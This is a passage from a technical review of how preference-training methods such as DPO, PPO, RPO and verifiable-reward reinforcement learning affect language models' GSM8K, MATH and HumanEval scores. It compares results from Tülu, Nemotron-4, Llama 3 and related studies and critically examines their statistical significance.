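| Llama 3 Instruct | 68.7 | 54.5 | 55.6 |

The 20.3 in the third row is probably wrong or the result of a formatting problem, because the same checkpoint scored 62.5 on MMLU, close to the 62.2 of the one trained on 40,000 answers. The apparent gain of 28 points is therefore unreliable. The gains in the other SFT rows are 4 to 9 points, all above the stricter unpaired threshold of just under 4 points at these scores.

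DPO lowered Llama 3 Instruct's score by 14.2 points, or about 187 problems. The drop is more than seven standard errors, far too large to be chance. Saeidi and colleagues copied these scores, so their table does not independently confirm the result.

### Why some models gained and others lost

A high starting score does not by itself explain the 14-point loss. Tülu 2 70B started at 73.0 and lost only 1.5 points after DPO. Its loss would be at most about 8 points within the margin of error.

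The condition of the starting checkpoint explains more. Saeidi and colleagues' table has no score for the pretrained model, but the closely related Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 50.6 with five examples in Djuhera and colleagues' tests. If the Llama 3 base model was about as good, SFT on general chat answers had lowered its score by 11 points or more, and the preference stage recovered part of the loss. None of the DPO or SimPO scores in the four SFT rows exceeds 50.6, which suggests that the gains restored an ability rather than adding one. Zephyr's answers to the startup problem fit this explanation, since the SFT checkpoint guessed and the DPO model wrote out the steps.

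A second experiment also suggests that the GSM8K score after DPO depends on the SFT checkpoint. Saeidi and colleagues ran DPO on the same 10,000 pairs from three SFT checkpoints. The resulting models scored 36.7 when SFT had used 10,000 answers, 49.8 when it had used 20,000 and 46.8 when it had used 40,000. Using more preference pairs made little difference. With the largest SFT set, 40,000 pairs gave 45.1, compared with 46.8 for 10,000.

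Llama 3 Instruct had less to recover and more to lose. How much it lost depended on the training objective. On the same starting model, seven methods gave these GSM8K scores, all from the *SimPO* paper:

| Method | GSM8K | Change from 68.7 |
|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | 68.2 | −0.5 |
| CPO | 67.8 | −0.9 |
| KTO | 66.4 | −2.3 |
| ORPO | 63.4 | −5.3 |
| IPO | 56.3 | −12.4 |
| SimPO | 55.6 | −13.1 |
| DPO | 54.5 | −14.2 |

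CPO and ORPO combine the preference objective with an SFT loss, which directly rewards the model for giving good answers a high probability. DPO's objective has no such term and depends only on how the two answers' probabilities change relative to each other, so it can improve while both answers become less likely. Suppose training halves the probability of the preferred answer and cuts the rejected one to a twentieth. With β at 0.1, the value Zephyr used, the term inside the logarithm in DPO's objective rises from 0.5 to 0.56, so the objective improves. The lost probability goes to other text, and nothing in the objective makes that text good mathematics.

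*SimPO* cites earlier work in which adding an SFT loss to the preference objective preserved mathematics scores. However, Saeidi and colleagues found that preferred answers still became less likely during training with CPO, which includes an SFT term. KTO, which has no SFT term, lost only 2.3 points.

Saeidi and colleagues' method, TPO, applies the SFT loss to a third answer, rated above both answers in the pair. Llama 3 Instruct scored 77 to 78 after TPO training, an apparent gain of about 9 points. But they measured TPO's score themselves and took the starting score from the *SimPO* paper, so some of the gain may come from differences in testing. When TPO started from the pretrained model, it scored between 51.2 and 53.0 at every data size, close to what the base model probably scored before any training. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in every training pair, DPO's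 GSM8K score fell to zero, while TPO, which still learned from the correct third answer, kept some of its accuracy.

Noise in the preference labels is another possible cause. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, analyse it with the standard preference model, in which a judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where r is an answer's true quality. If A is better by 1, the judge still picks B about 27 percent of the time. Such mistakes average out over many comparisons, but if a good answer appears in the data only once and loses, training pushes the model away from it.

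Rashidinejad and Tian prove that this can damage a model that was already as good as possible. In their example, there are three possible answers with qualities between 0 and 1, and the trained model's average quality drops by more than 0.1 with a probability of at least 1/(e(1+e)), about 10 percent. The result covers DPO, SimPO and DPO with an added SFT loss, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model does not prevent the damage. The proof does not show how often this happens in a language model. In their experiments, DPO and SimPO sometimes significantly lowered GSM8K scores, while their own method, which gives less weight to pairs with doubtful labels, maintained or improved them.

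This could help explain the difference between Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 2 70B. GPT-4 rated the answers in Tülu 2's pairs, whereas for Llama 3 Instruct a reward model called ArmoRM picked the best and worst of five sampled answers. Saeidi and colleagues judged the ArmoRM data to be noisier. The two experiments also differ in model size, training settings and SFT data, so it is unclear which difference mattered most. Training both a lightly tuned checkpoint and a finished chat model on the same pairs with the same settings would help settle this.

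None of these Llama 3 results includes a programming test. The best evidence of how general preference data affects coding is still the three Tülu 2 models, where DPO changed HumanEval scores by at most 3.1 points.

### Open-ended reinforcement learning in 2026

Reinforcement learning on writing and instruction-following prompts need not lower mathematics scores either. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained four chat models on 13,000 prompts, made up of 5,000 with precise instructions to follow, 5,000 writing tasks and 3,000 requests for help with a decision. They added no mathematics or science problems.

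Their reward has up to three parts, each between 0 and 1. Before training, GPT-5 wrote a weighted list of criteria for each prompt, and another model later judged whether an answer met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. This gives the rubric score s_r. The same judge rated the answer as a whole (s_g). Where a prompt contained requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, short programs checked them, and s_c is the share that passed. The reward is

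$$R=\begin{cases}\dfrac{s_r+s_c+\alpha s_g}{2+\alpha}&\text{if the prompt has checkable requirements}\\[2ex]\dfrac{s_r+\alpha s_g}{1+\alpha}&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The weight α on the overall impression fell from 1 to 0 over 800 training steps. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average.

Weng and colleagues report mathematics scores for two of the four models, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7-Flash. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 problems from an American school competition and is much harder than GSM8K.

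| Model | GSM8K, before → after | Change | AIME 2024, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 96.4 → 96.6 | +0.2 | 80.7 → 81.3 | +0.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 95.5 → 96.1 | +0.6 | 90.1 → 92.7 | +2.6 |

The GSM8K gains are about 3 and 8 problems out of 1,319, both below the paired threshold of about 1 point at this accuracy. The AIME gains are each less than one problem. The results therefore give no sign of improvement, and they make a loss of more than about 1 point on GSM8K unlikely. This limit is much tighter than the one from the Tülu 2 results because the test is larger and the scores are near the top of the scale. Because the scores are so high, GSM8K can reveal little about changes in harder mathematics, and 30 AIME problems are too few to measure those changes.

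Both models were already chat models before this training, as was Llama 3 Instruct before DPO lowered its score by 14 points. Weng and colleagues rewarded answers that each model generated during training rather than stored answers, which may have kept the model closer to methods it already used well. They also tested the models in a mode that produces long reasoning before the answer, and scored only the final answer.

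The result does not extend to training with a general chat reward model, because the reward in that experiment used prompt-specific criteria and program checks. Weng and colleagues also trained one smaller model with an off-the-shelf reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. This raised the model's score on a writing test by 8.3 points and lowered its score on an instruction-following test by 1.0, whereas training with their own reward raised the scores by 8.9 and 12.1. That comparison did not include mathematics.

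## Preference training that includes mathematics and code

In preference data built from everyday assistant prompts, a correct answer is preferred only if the judge notices that it is correct. Developers who want preference training to improve mathematics and code therefore add prompts from those subjects, and some also change how they decide which answer is preferred.

### How a pair gets its label

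*Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes three ways NVIDIA labelled pairs for a chat model with 340 billion parameters. For problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, the team compared each answer with the reference answer, then paired a correct answer (preferred) with an incorrect one (rejected). For prompts without a reference answer, which were the majority, the team first had a language model compare two answers. Such judges can favour an answer for its position in the prompt, so the team ran each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time, and kept the pair only if the same answer won both times.

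The team later switched to its own reward model, which scores each answer separately. RewardBench tests how often a judge picks the better of two answers. On its hard chat questions, the reward model was right 87 percent of the time and the language model 54 percent, when guessing would be right half the time. NVIDIA trained the reward model on about 10,000 examples that people had rated on five qualities, including correctness. The model predicts how correct a person would think an answer is, without solving the problem itself.

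Comparing a solution with a reference answer checks only the final number, so a solution that reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel out will be preferred to a careful one with a slip in the last line. For code, developers can run unit tests and pair a program that passes with one that fails, though the labels are only as reliable as the tests. Meta used tests in a similar way to choose solutions for Code Llama's SFT data.

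NVIDIA found that 13 of the 30 reference answers for MT-Bench's reasoning, mathematics and coding questions were wrong. A judge that relies on a wrong reference answer can misgrade responses, so the MT-Bench mathematics scores of Llama 2-Chat and Tülu 2 are less reliable than they look.

### DPO and PPO on the same pairs

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) followed up their Tülu 2 work with *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, which compared the two methods. They started every run from the 13B Tülu 2 model after SFT, trained PPO's reward model on the same preference pairs that DPO used, and ran PPO on the same prompts.

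The mathematics test was GSM8K with eight worked examples. The code tests were HumanEval+ and MBPP+ (MBPP with more unit tests), both scored at pass@10. Most of the results are averages of two tests. "Reasoning" averages GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, and "coding" averages HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

| Preference data | Source of the judgements | Reasoning, DPO | Reasoning, PPO | Coding, DPO | Coding, PPO |
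|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | | 47.8 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 45.1 |
| StackExchange | Readers' votes on answers | 47.8 | 47.8 | 42.4 | 46.4 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Volunteers comparing chatbots | 50.2 | 49.2 | 45.9 | 46.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's crowdworkers | 47.6 | 48.6 | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| Nectar | Language models | 45.8 | 51.2 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 50.9 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 47.7 |

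PPO raised the coding average slightly on all five datasets, while DPO raised it on two and lowered it on three. PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 2.9 points on average. Most of that gap comes from StackExchange and Nectar, where DPO lost 2.7 and 6.1 points. If the methods were equally good, one would still beat the other on all five datasets about one time in 16. That figure assumes independent results, but all five share a starting checkpoint.

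On GSM8K alone, the SFT checkpoint scored 46.0 and PPO with UltraFeedback scored 53.0. Ivison and colleagues show DPO's score only in a plot, but they report that PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 points overall. The overall gap is for models trained on UltraFeedback. If the mathematics gap is too, DPO scored about 50.5. The GSM8K scores are again all multiples of 0.5, which suggests a test of 200 problems, so PPO would have gained 14 problems and DPO about 9. Only PPO's gain reaches the paired threshold of about 7 points.

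PPO may have helped partly by changing how the model answers. PPO-trained models were far more likely than DPO-trained ones to write out their steps on mathematics problems when the prompt contained no examples. SFT on worked solutions had a similar effect on LLaMA.

The choice of dataset mattered at least as much as the choice of method. After DPO on each of 14 datasets, the coding average was between 37.7 and 46.6, above the SFT checkpoint for seven datasets and below it for the other seven. The best coding result came from PRM800K, a set of mathematics solutions. For each problem, Ivison and colleagues paired a solution that reached the right answer with one that did not. These 6,949 pairs raised reasoning by only 1.9 points and coding by only 1.5. Half a million StackExchange pairs lowered coding by 5.5 points, although the site covers programming. This suggests that readers' votes for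 helpful explanations are a poor substitute for running the code.

On Llama 3 8B, with the same SFT data, DPO lowered the reasoning score from 58.6 to 56.2 and the coding score from 56.4 to 55.6. PPO with a reward model of the same size lowered both by less, to 57.0 and 55.9. The changes are small, but they show that a recipe that helped one base model may not help another.

### Larger reward models and more mathematics prompts

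Ivison and colleagues then varied the reward model for PPO, using two sizes and two sets of training pairs. The larger set combines UltraFeedback with five other datasets, including PRM800K and StackExchange, and has about 260,000 pairs in total. They also tested each reward model without PPO, by using it to pick the best of 16 answers from the SFT checkpoint.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best of 16 SFT answers | GSM8K after PPO | Coding after PPO |
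|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 60.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| 13B, larger set | 60.5 | 51.0 | 46.8 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 67.0 | 58.0 | 47.3 |
| 70B, larger set | 67.5 | 51.5 | 46.1 |

With UltraFeedback, going from 13B to 70B raised the GSM8K score after PPO by another 5 points, for a total gain of 12 points over the SFT checkpoint. The 12-point gain is about 24 problems out of 200, which exceeds even the unpaired threshold. Coding scores hardly changed.

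All four reward models could find correct solutions among the SFT checkpoint's answers, including the two trained only on GPT-4's general ratings. PPO turned only part of this ability into higher scores. The two 70B reward models were almost equally good at picking answers, but PPO gained 12 points with one and 5.5 with the other. Ivison and colleagues conclude that better reward models do not reliably produce better chat models.

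Only the best-of-16 experiment has separate scores for the two coding tests, this time at pass@1. When the 70B UltraFeedback model selected the responses, HumanEval+ rose from 19.3 to 37.2 and MBPP+ from 38.1 to 41.4. The coding averages may therefore hide uneven changes in the two tests.

Adding mathematics prompts helped only when the reward model was strong enough to score the answers accurately. With prompts from the GSM8K training set, PPO with a 70B reward model raised the score from 46 to 62, the best result in the study. PPO never saw the reference answers, so the reward was only an estimate of what a judge would prefer. The 13B UltraFeedback reward model gave worse results with the GSM8K prompts than with its own prompts. When Ivison and colleagues mixed mathematics and coding prompts into the general set, GSM8K scores rose for two of the four reward models and fell for the other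 two.

Training for longer also hurt mathematics. In a run of three passes over the prompts, the GSM8K score peaked after the first pass and then declined, while the score on AlpacaEval 2, a newer version of AlpacaEval, kept rising. Using only the chat score to decide when to stop would therefore have led to a lower GSM8K score than stopping after the first pass.

### Different pairs, same starting model

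Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, kept the DPO settings fixed and changed only the preference pairs. They started from Llama 3.1 8B after SFT on the Tülu 3 mixture, and repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B after SFT on the same data. Five of their datasets were public collections, including TuluDPO, the preference data from Tülu 3, and ORPO-mix, a general mixture named after the ORPO training method. HelpSteer contains human ratings of answers to general prompts, and Code-Preference-Pairs contains only programming tasks.

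They also built new mixtures from all five. A 70B Llama model rated how well written each prompt was, and a separate reward model called FsfairX scored both answers in each pair. They used these labels in three steps:

- The quality filter keeps pairs whose prompt earned a rating of good or excellent.
- The reward filter keeps pairs in which FsfairX scored the preferred answer above the rejected one.
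- The task step adds further mathematics and code pairs, and restores some information requests and reasoning problems that the filters had thinned out.

The full recipe, called UltraMix, has about 190,000 pairs, 30 percent fewer than TuluDPO. The three partial versions in the table leave out one or more steps.

| DPO data | Llama GSM8K | Llama MATH | Llama HumanEval | Qwen GSM8K | Qwen MATH | Qwen HumanEval |
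|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 76.19 | 12.08 | 57.93 | 71.27 | 36.21 | 72.66 |
| HelpSteer | 76.88 | 14.88 | 59.15 | 71.87 | 37.72 | 76.27 |
| UltraFeedback | 78.47 | 18.81 | 61.59 | 74.93 | 39.19 | 76.05 |
| ORPO-mix | 81.96 | 20.39 | 64.63 | 77.33 | 41.92 | 78.66 |
| TuluDPO | 79.48 | 22.66 | 67.24 | 76.84 | 43.13 | 80.49 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 76.35 | 15.11 | 70.68 | 72.24 | 36.34 | 84.54 |
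| Reward filter only | 74.97 | 13.82 | 59.05 | 70.13 | 40.30 | 73.66 |
| Quality filter only | 76.65 | 20.17 | 64.07 | 71.49 | 42.60 | 73.78 |
| Quality filter and task step | 79.76 | 19.79 | 60.98 | 77.69 | 42.88 | 74.39 |
| UltraMix (all three) | 82.48 | 23.56 | 69.05 | 82.70 | 49.55 | 82.27 |

After DPO, Llama scored between 74.97 and 82.48 on GSM8K and between 13.82 and 23.56 on MATH, depending on which of four mixtures of preference pairs it was trained on. These ranges equal about 99 GSM8K problems and 487 MATH problems, both far more than chance would explain. On Qwen, the four mixtures ranked in the same order on GSM8K, with a wider range of 12.6 points. The mixtures also differ in size, so some runs had more training steps than others.

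The worst mixture, which used only the reward filter, lowered the GSM8K score by 1.2 points from the SFT checkpoint on Llama and by 1.1 points on Qwen. Both drops could be due to chance. On MATH, every set of pairs raised the score above the SFT checkpoint's, though Code-Preference-Pairs raised it by only 0.1 points on Qwen.

The low scores for the reward filter are hard to explain. When Djuhera and colleagues applied it to each of the five public datasets separately, 19 of the 20 GSM8K and MATH scores on the two models rose. But Llama trained on the pooled mixture with the reward filter scored lower on both tests than Llama trained on any of the five filtered datasets. The filter itself therefore seems harmless, and the cause may be the proportions in which the datasets were pooled, which the paper does not report for this version.

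The public datasets rank differently partly because they cover different subjects. ORPO-mix has the largest share of mathematics, 29 percent as classified by the labelling model, and gave the best GSM8K scores of the five. Code-Preference-Pairs raised HumanEval by 12.8 points on Llama and 11.9 on Qwen, the largest coding gains in the table, but changed GSM8K by 1 point or less. Djuhera and colleagues give the share of mathematics in TuluDPO as 17 percent in one place and 5.3 percent in another, so the true share is uncertain.

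UltraFeedback, a general dataset with no special focus on mathematics, also raised GSM8K scores, by 2.3 points on Llama and 3.7 on Qwen. Djuhera and colleagues tried the same datasets on six more SFT checkpoints with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The UltraFeedback and ORPO-mix labels are swapped between their summary and their detailed results for these six, so it is unclear which scores belong to which dataset. Both sets of scores are above the SFT checkpoint on all six models, so UltraFeedback raised GSM8K on all eight models, by somewhere between 1 and 12 points. The 14-point loss on Llama 3 Instruct therefore looks like an exception tied to that starting model, its preference pairs or its training settings, rather than the usual result of DPO on general data.

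### Nemotron-4 stage by stage

NVIDIA's table for Nemotron-4 340B, a much larger model, covers every post-training stage. The team ran SFT in two steps, first on about 800,000 coding examples and then on 200,000 examples of all kinds, which included 2 percent of the earlier coding examples to limit forgetting. It then applied DPO, followed by three rounds of a variant called reward-aware preference optimization (RPO). All scores are zero-shot, and the HumanEval scores are pass@1.

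| Checkpoint | GSM8K | Change | HumanEval | Change | HumanEval problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code SFT | 77.6 | | 70.7 | | 116 |
| General SFT | 87.9 | +10.3 | 66.5 | −4.2 | 109 |
| DPO | 88.5 | +0.6 | 67.1 | +0.6 | 110 |
| RPO, round 1 | 91.1 | +2.6 | 70.7 | +3.6 | 116 |
| RPO, round 2 | 91.8 | +0.7 | 68.3 | −2.4 | 112 |
| RPO, round 3 (released model) | 92.3 | +0.5 | 73.2 | +4.9 | 120 |

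The base model scored 57.3 on HumanEval, 13.4 points below the checkpoint after code SFT. The gap probably reflects both training and a different test protocol, because the team tested the base model in a separate evaluation. There is no GSM8K score for the base model.

The preference stages raised GSM8K by 4.4 points and removed about a third of the errors left after SFT. The first round of RPO contributed 2.6 of those points, a gain large enough to distinguish from noise by itself, unlike DPO's 0.6. HumanEval rose by 6.7 points, or 11 problems, just under the threshold of about 7 points for a significant paired difference. Individual rounds changed the score by a few problems each, and the drop in the second round contradicts NVIDIA's description of RPO as improving every score uniformly.

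The preference data included the GSM8K and MATH training problems, with responses labelled by checking them against the reference answers. It also included synthetic mathematics and Python prompts and real conversations. Part of the GSM8K gain therefore comes from training on problems similar to those in the test. For code, the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* mentions programs that check formatting instructions but no unit tests, so NVIDIA presumably ranked most coding answers with its reward model.

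NVIDIA's DPO runs made the preferred and rejected answers both less likely, as DPO's objective allows, and the team added a small SFT loss on the preferred answers to counter this. RPO also changes the target, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{D}\left[\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\;\Big\|\;\eta\big(r^*(x,y_c)-r^*(x,y_r)\big)\right]$$

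where r* is the reward model's score and η is a scaling factor that the team set to 1. The function D[a‖b] uses σ to turn a and b into probabilities and measures the KL divergence between them.

The loss is zero when a, the model's gap between the two answers, equals b, the gap in reward. If the preferred answer's reward is only 0.5 higher, training stops widening the model's gap once it reaches 0.5. DPO would keep widening it and could make the model unlearn a rejected answer that was nearly as good.

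The table does not show how much of the gain comes from this change, because RPO also used more preference pairs than DPO (300,000 versus 160,000) and a looser quality filter on the preferred answers.

### Losses on mathematics pairs

Preference training on mathematics can also lower mathematics scores. *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) applied ordinary DPO to four 7B and 8B models that had already received SFT on synthetic mathematics problems. The training problems came from the GSM8K and MATH training sets. AddSub, in the last column, is a set of 395 simple addition and subtraction word problems.

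| Model | GSM8K, before → after DPO | Change | MATH, before → after | AddSub, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 77.7 → 70.7 | −7.0 | 28.2 → 24.8 | 86.6 → 53.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 78.5 → 62.3 | −16.2 | 32.6 → 23.4 | 88.4 → 60.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 86.4 → 87.3 | +0.9 | 51.7 → 51.7 | 87.6 → 86.6 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 88.3 → 27.3 | −61.0 | 53.9 → 20.0 | 92.7 → 25.6 |

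MetaMath-Mistral-7B, a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on the MetaMath mathematics dataset, lost 7.0 points, which is about 92 problems and roughly four standard errors. Llama 3 lost more than twice as much, and Qwen2's score collapsed. The paper reports Qwen2's loss on MATH as 23.9 points, but the scores it lists differ by 33.9.

Xu and colleagues repeat an explanation from earlier work on Step-DPO. The log-probability of a solution is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, so lowering the probability of a rejected solution lowers the probability of every step in it. If a five-step solution goes wrong only in the last step, DPO also discourages the four correct steps. Step-DPO trains only on the first wrong step and a correct replacement. It raised GSM8K scores by 0.1 to 1.9 points on the same four models.

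Xu and colleagues' own method keeps all the steps and weights each one by a score r_i between 0 and 1, which comes from a reward model trained to judge single steps:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}}\;\text{(preferred solution)},\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}}\;\text{(rejected solution)}$$

One preference-training method gives the most weight to the steps in a rejected solution that are most likely to be wrong. It raised the GSM8K score of MetaMath-Mistral-7B by 3.7 points and the scores of the other models by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

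Two of the paper's results fit the step explanation poorly, although it is plausible. It predicts the greatest damage on problems that need long solutions, but MetaMath-Mistral-7B lost 33 points on AddSub, whose problems are short, and only 7 on GSM8K. The weighting also seems too mild to explain why Qwen2 lost 61 points with ordinary DPO and gained 1 with the weighted method. By the paper's account, the method becomes ordinary DPO when γ is 0 and all steps have equal weights. Xu and colleagues set γ to 0.5, and because the scores lie between 0 and 1, no step in a solution can weigh more than about 1.65 times as much as another.

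The preference pairs may account for more of the difference. For their own method, Xu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per problem and paired the four best-scored correct ones with the four worst-scored incorrect ones, but they do not make clear whether ordinary DPO used the same pairs. Another possible cause is the drop NVIDIA observed in the probability of both the preferred and rejected answers, which could harm short and long solutions alike. Running ordinary DPO on Xu and colleagues' pairs and tracking the probability of the preferred solutions would help separate these causes.

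## Adding rewards checked by a program: Tulu 3 and OLMo

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, DPO learned from a fixed collection of solutions and made three of four models worse at the skill it was meant to improve. Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward trains on answers the model generates during training. Lambert and colleagues made this the last stage of Tülu 3, after SFT and DPO. They published scores after each stage for models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, so readers can separate the effect of the verifiable reward from the effects of the earlier stages.

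### How the final stage of Tülu 3 works

The checking program gives 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and PPO trains the DPO checkpoint on that reward. Half of the roughly 30,000 prompts are GSM8K and MATH training problems, and the other half are checkable instructions. None of the prompts require writing code, so any change in the HumanEval score at this stage is a side effect.

The training checks closely match the tests. Each GSM8K training prompt includes the same eight worked examples as the test prompt, and the program compares the last number in the answer with the reference. For MATH, it uses the same lenient extraction rule as the test. An answer that never ends gets a reward of −10. Part of any gain in test scores may therefore come from the model learning to put its answer where the program checks for it and then stop.

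PPO also needs a value model, a second network that predicts, partway through an answer, how much reward the answer will earn. PPO uses this prediction to judge which parts of an answer helped. Lambert and colleagues got the best GSM8K scores when they started the value model from a general chat reward model rather than from the DPO checkpoint. A general reward model can therefore be useful even if it isn't used to compute the reward.

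### The 405B model

Lambert and colleagues changed the recipe for the largest model, training it only on the 7,500 MATH problems, because it was already close to the ceiling on GSM8K after DPO and the instruction prompts had helped little in early runs. Its MATH test score rose by more than 5 points within 25 steps. They stopped after 75 steps for lack of compute, while the score was still rising.

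| Tülu 3 405B | SFT | DPO | Verifiable reward (released) | Change at DPO | Change at final stage | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 | −3.5 | +7.4 | +3.9 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 | +0.6 | +1.3 | +1.9 |
| HumanEval pass@10 | 95.7 | 97.2 | 95.9 | +1.5 | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| HumanEval+ pass@10 | 93.3 | 93.9 | 92.9 | +0.6 | −1.0 | −0.4 |

The released model scored 3.9 points higher on MATH than the SFT model, but the score fell before it rose. DPO lowered it by 3.5 points, or about 175 of the 5,000 problems, and training with the verifiable reward then raised it by 7.4 points, or about 370 problems. Nearly half of the final stage's gain therefore made up for the loss during DPO. Both changes are well above the unpaired threshold of about 1.9 points. During DPO, the model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 30.4 to 49.8, so its answers to everyday prompts improved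 while its mathematics got worse.

The loss may come from the stored answers in the preference pairs. When Lambert and colleagues compared their own preference data with UltraFeedback, their data had the larger advantage at 70B, which they suggest is because weaker models wrote most of UltraFeedback's answers. A 405B model would have even less to learn from weaker models and might pick up their mistakes. Limited tuning may also have contributed, since the team did little at this size because of the cost, but both explanations are guesses.

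The final stage raised the GSM8K score by about 17 problems, although it contained no GSM8K prompts. The gain is just above the paired threshold of 1.2 points, so practice on competition problems may have carried over to easier ones. The HumanEval scores changed by two or three problems each, too few to interpret.

### The 8B and 70B models

The two smaller models trained on all three sources of verifiable prompts.

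| Model | Test | SFT | DPO | Verifiable reward (released) | Change at DPO | Change at final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | +10.5 | +1.7 |
| 8B | GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | +8.1 | +3.3 |
| 8B | HumanEval pass@10 | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| 8B | HumanEval+ pass@10 | 81.4 | 78.6 | 79.2 | −2.8 | +0.6 |
| 70B | MATH | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 | +8.6 | +0.7 |
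| 70B | GSM8K | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 | +2.4 | 0.0 |
| 70B | HumanEval pass@10 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| 70B | HumanEval+ pass@10 | 87.3 | 88.4 | 88.0 | +1.1 | −0.4 |

At these sizes, DPO produced most of the improvement in mathematics. It accounts for 10.5 of the 12.2 points that the 8B model gained on MATH after SFT, and 8.1 of the 11.4 on GSM8K. DPO on general chat data had not detectably changed Tülu 2's GSM8K scores. The Tülu 3 preference data was broader, with about 35,000 mathematics prompts and 14,000 coding prompts among roughly 425,000. GPT-4o rated the answers without checking them, but it can probably recognize many wrong solutions at this level.

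At 8B, the verifiable reward had its clearest effect on GSM8K, where the model gained 3.3 points, or about 44 more problems solved. The MATH gain of 1.7 points is above the paired threshold (about 1.4) but below the unpaired one. It is also probably a little inflated, because Lambert and colleagues tested the model every 100 steps and released the checkpoint with the best combined scores on MATH and IFEval, a test of instruction-following. The GSM8K gain is less affected because they did not use that test to choose the checkpoint. Some 8B runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K but did worse on other tests, and the team did not release them.

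At 70B, the final stage changed little. Lambert and colleagues think the GSM8K score was already near its ceiling and that a low learning rate kept the model close to its starting point. The drift penalty may also have contributed. They give the penalty's value for this run as 0.07 in one place and 0.7 in another, and the larger value would restrict how far the model could move much more.

On HumanEval, the 8B model lost about 4 problems during DPO and regained none. A loss of this size could easily be chance.

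These tables don't include scores for the three models' Llama 3.1 base models. The closest substitute is the 24-point gain on GSM8K that Djuhera and colleagues measured with the same SFT mixture at 8B. They used five worked examples rather than eight, so the two sets of results can't be combined in one table of scores by training stage.

### Tests kept out of development

Lambert and colleagues used GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval to choose their data and settings, which makes the scores on those tests somewhat optimistic. They did not look at a second group of tests until the models were finished. This group includes DeepMind Mathematics, which covers 56 categories of questions, and BigCodeBench-Hard, which has 148 difficult programming tasks scored at pass@10.

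| Model | Test | SFT | DPO | Verifiable reward (released) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | DeepMind Mathematics | 32.3 | 33.0 | 35.4 |
| 70B | DeepMind Mathematics | 49.7 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| 8B | BigCodeBench-Hard | 11.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| 70B | BigCodeBench-Hard | 12.2 | 23.0 | 21.6 |

The large DPO gains on MATH almost disappear on DeepMind Mathematics. The 8B model gained 10.5 points on MATH but 0.7 on DeepMind Mathematics, and the 70B model gained 8.6 on the first and lost 0.3 on the second. Lambert and colleagues conclude that they overfitted to MATH to some extent, mainly through formatting. MATH answers often use LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. Their models also used it on DeepMind Mathematics, where it interfered with the reasoning and made answer extraction fail. The MATH gains may therefore overstate the improvement in mathematics, and the DeepMind scores may understate it.

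The verifiable reward raised the 8B model's score on the new test by 2.4 points, more than it raised the model's score on MATH. This is some evidence that the final stage improved the model's mathematical ability in general, and not only its performance on the two tests that supplied the training problems.

On code, Lambert and colleagues write that the later stages still improved performance on the harder unseen test. This is true at 70B, where DPO raised the number of solved tasks from 18 to 34, more than chance would explain. The 8B model fell from 17 solved tasks to 14 and then 11. That loss is too small to be conclusive, but it is consistent with the drop on HumanEval.

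### Experiments on the Tülu 3 recipe

Removing the mathematics data from the 8B model's SFT mixture lowered GSM8K from 76.2 to 64.1 and MATH from 31.5 to 23.5. HumanEval barely changed, from 86.2 to 86.0. DeepMind Mathematics, an unseen test, fell from 32.3 to 23.3, so the benefit of mathematics data in SFT carried over to it, unlike most of the apparent benefit of DPO.

Adding more mathematics and code to the preference data was less successful. Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o invent problems suited to imaginary people, such as a machine learning researcher, and made preference pairs from them. Neither the mathematics pairs nor the code pairs raised the scores they targeted, and both slightly lowered the average over all tests. The team left them out of the final mixture. Similar pairs for instruction-following did raise instruction-following scores.

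Using a better judge did not improve mathematics scores either. The team trained five DPO models on the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and answers, each with ratings from a different judge, ranging from Llama 3.1 70B to GPT-4o. GSM8K scores ranged from 74.8 to 75.5 and MATH scores from 20.1 to 20.9, both within the margin of error.

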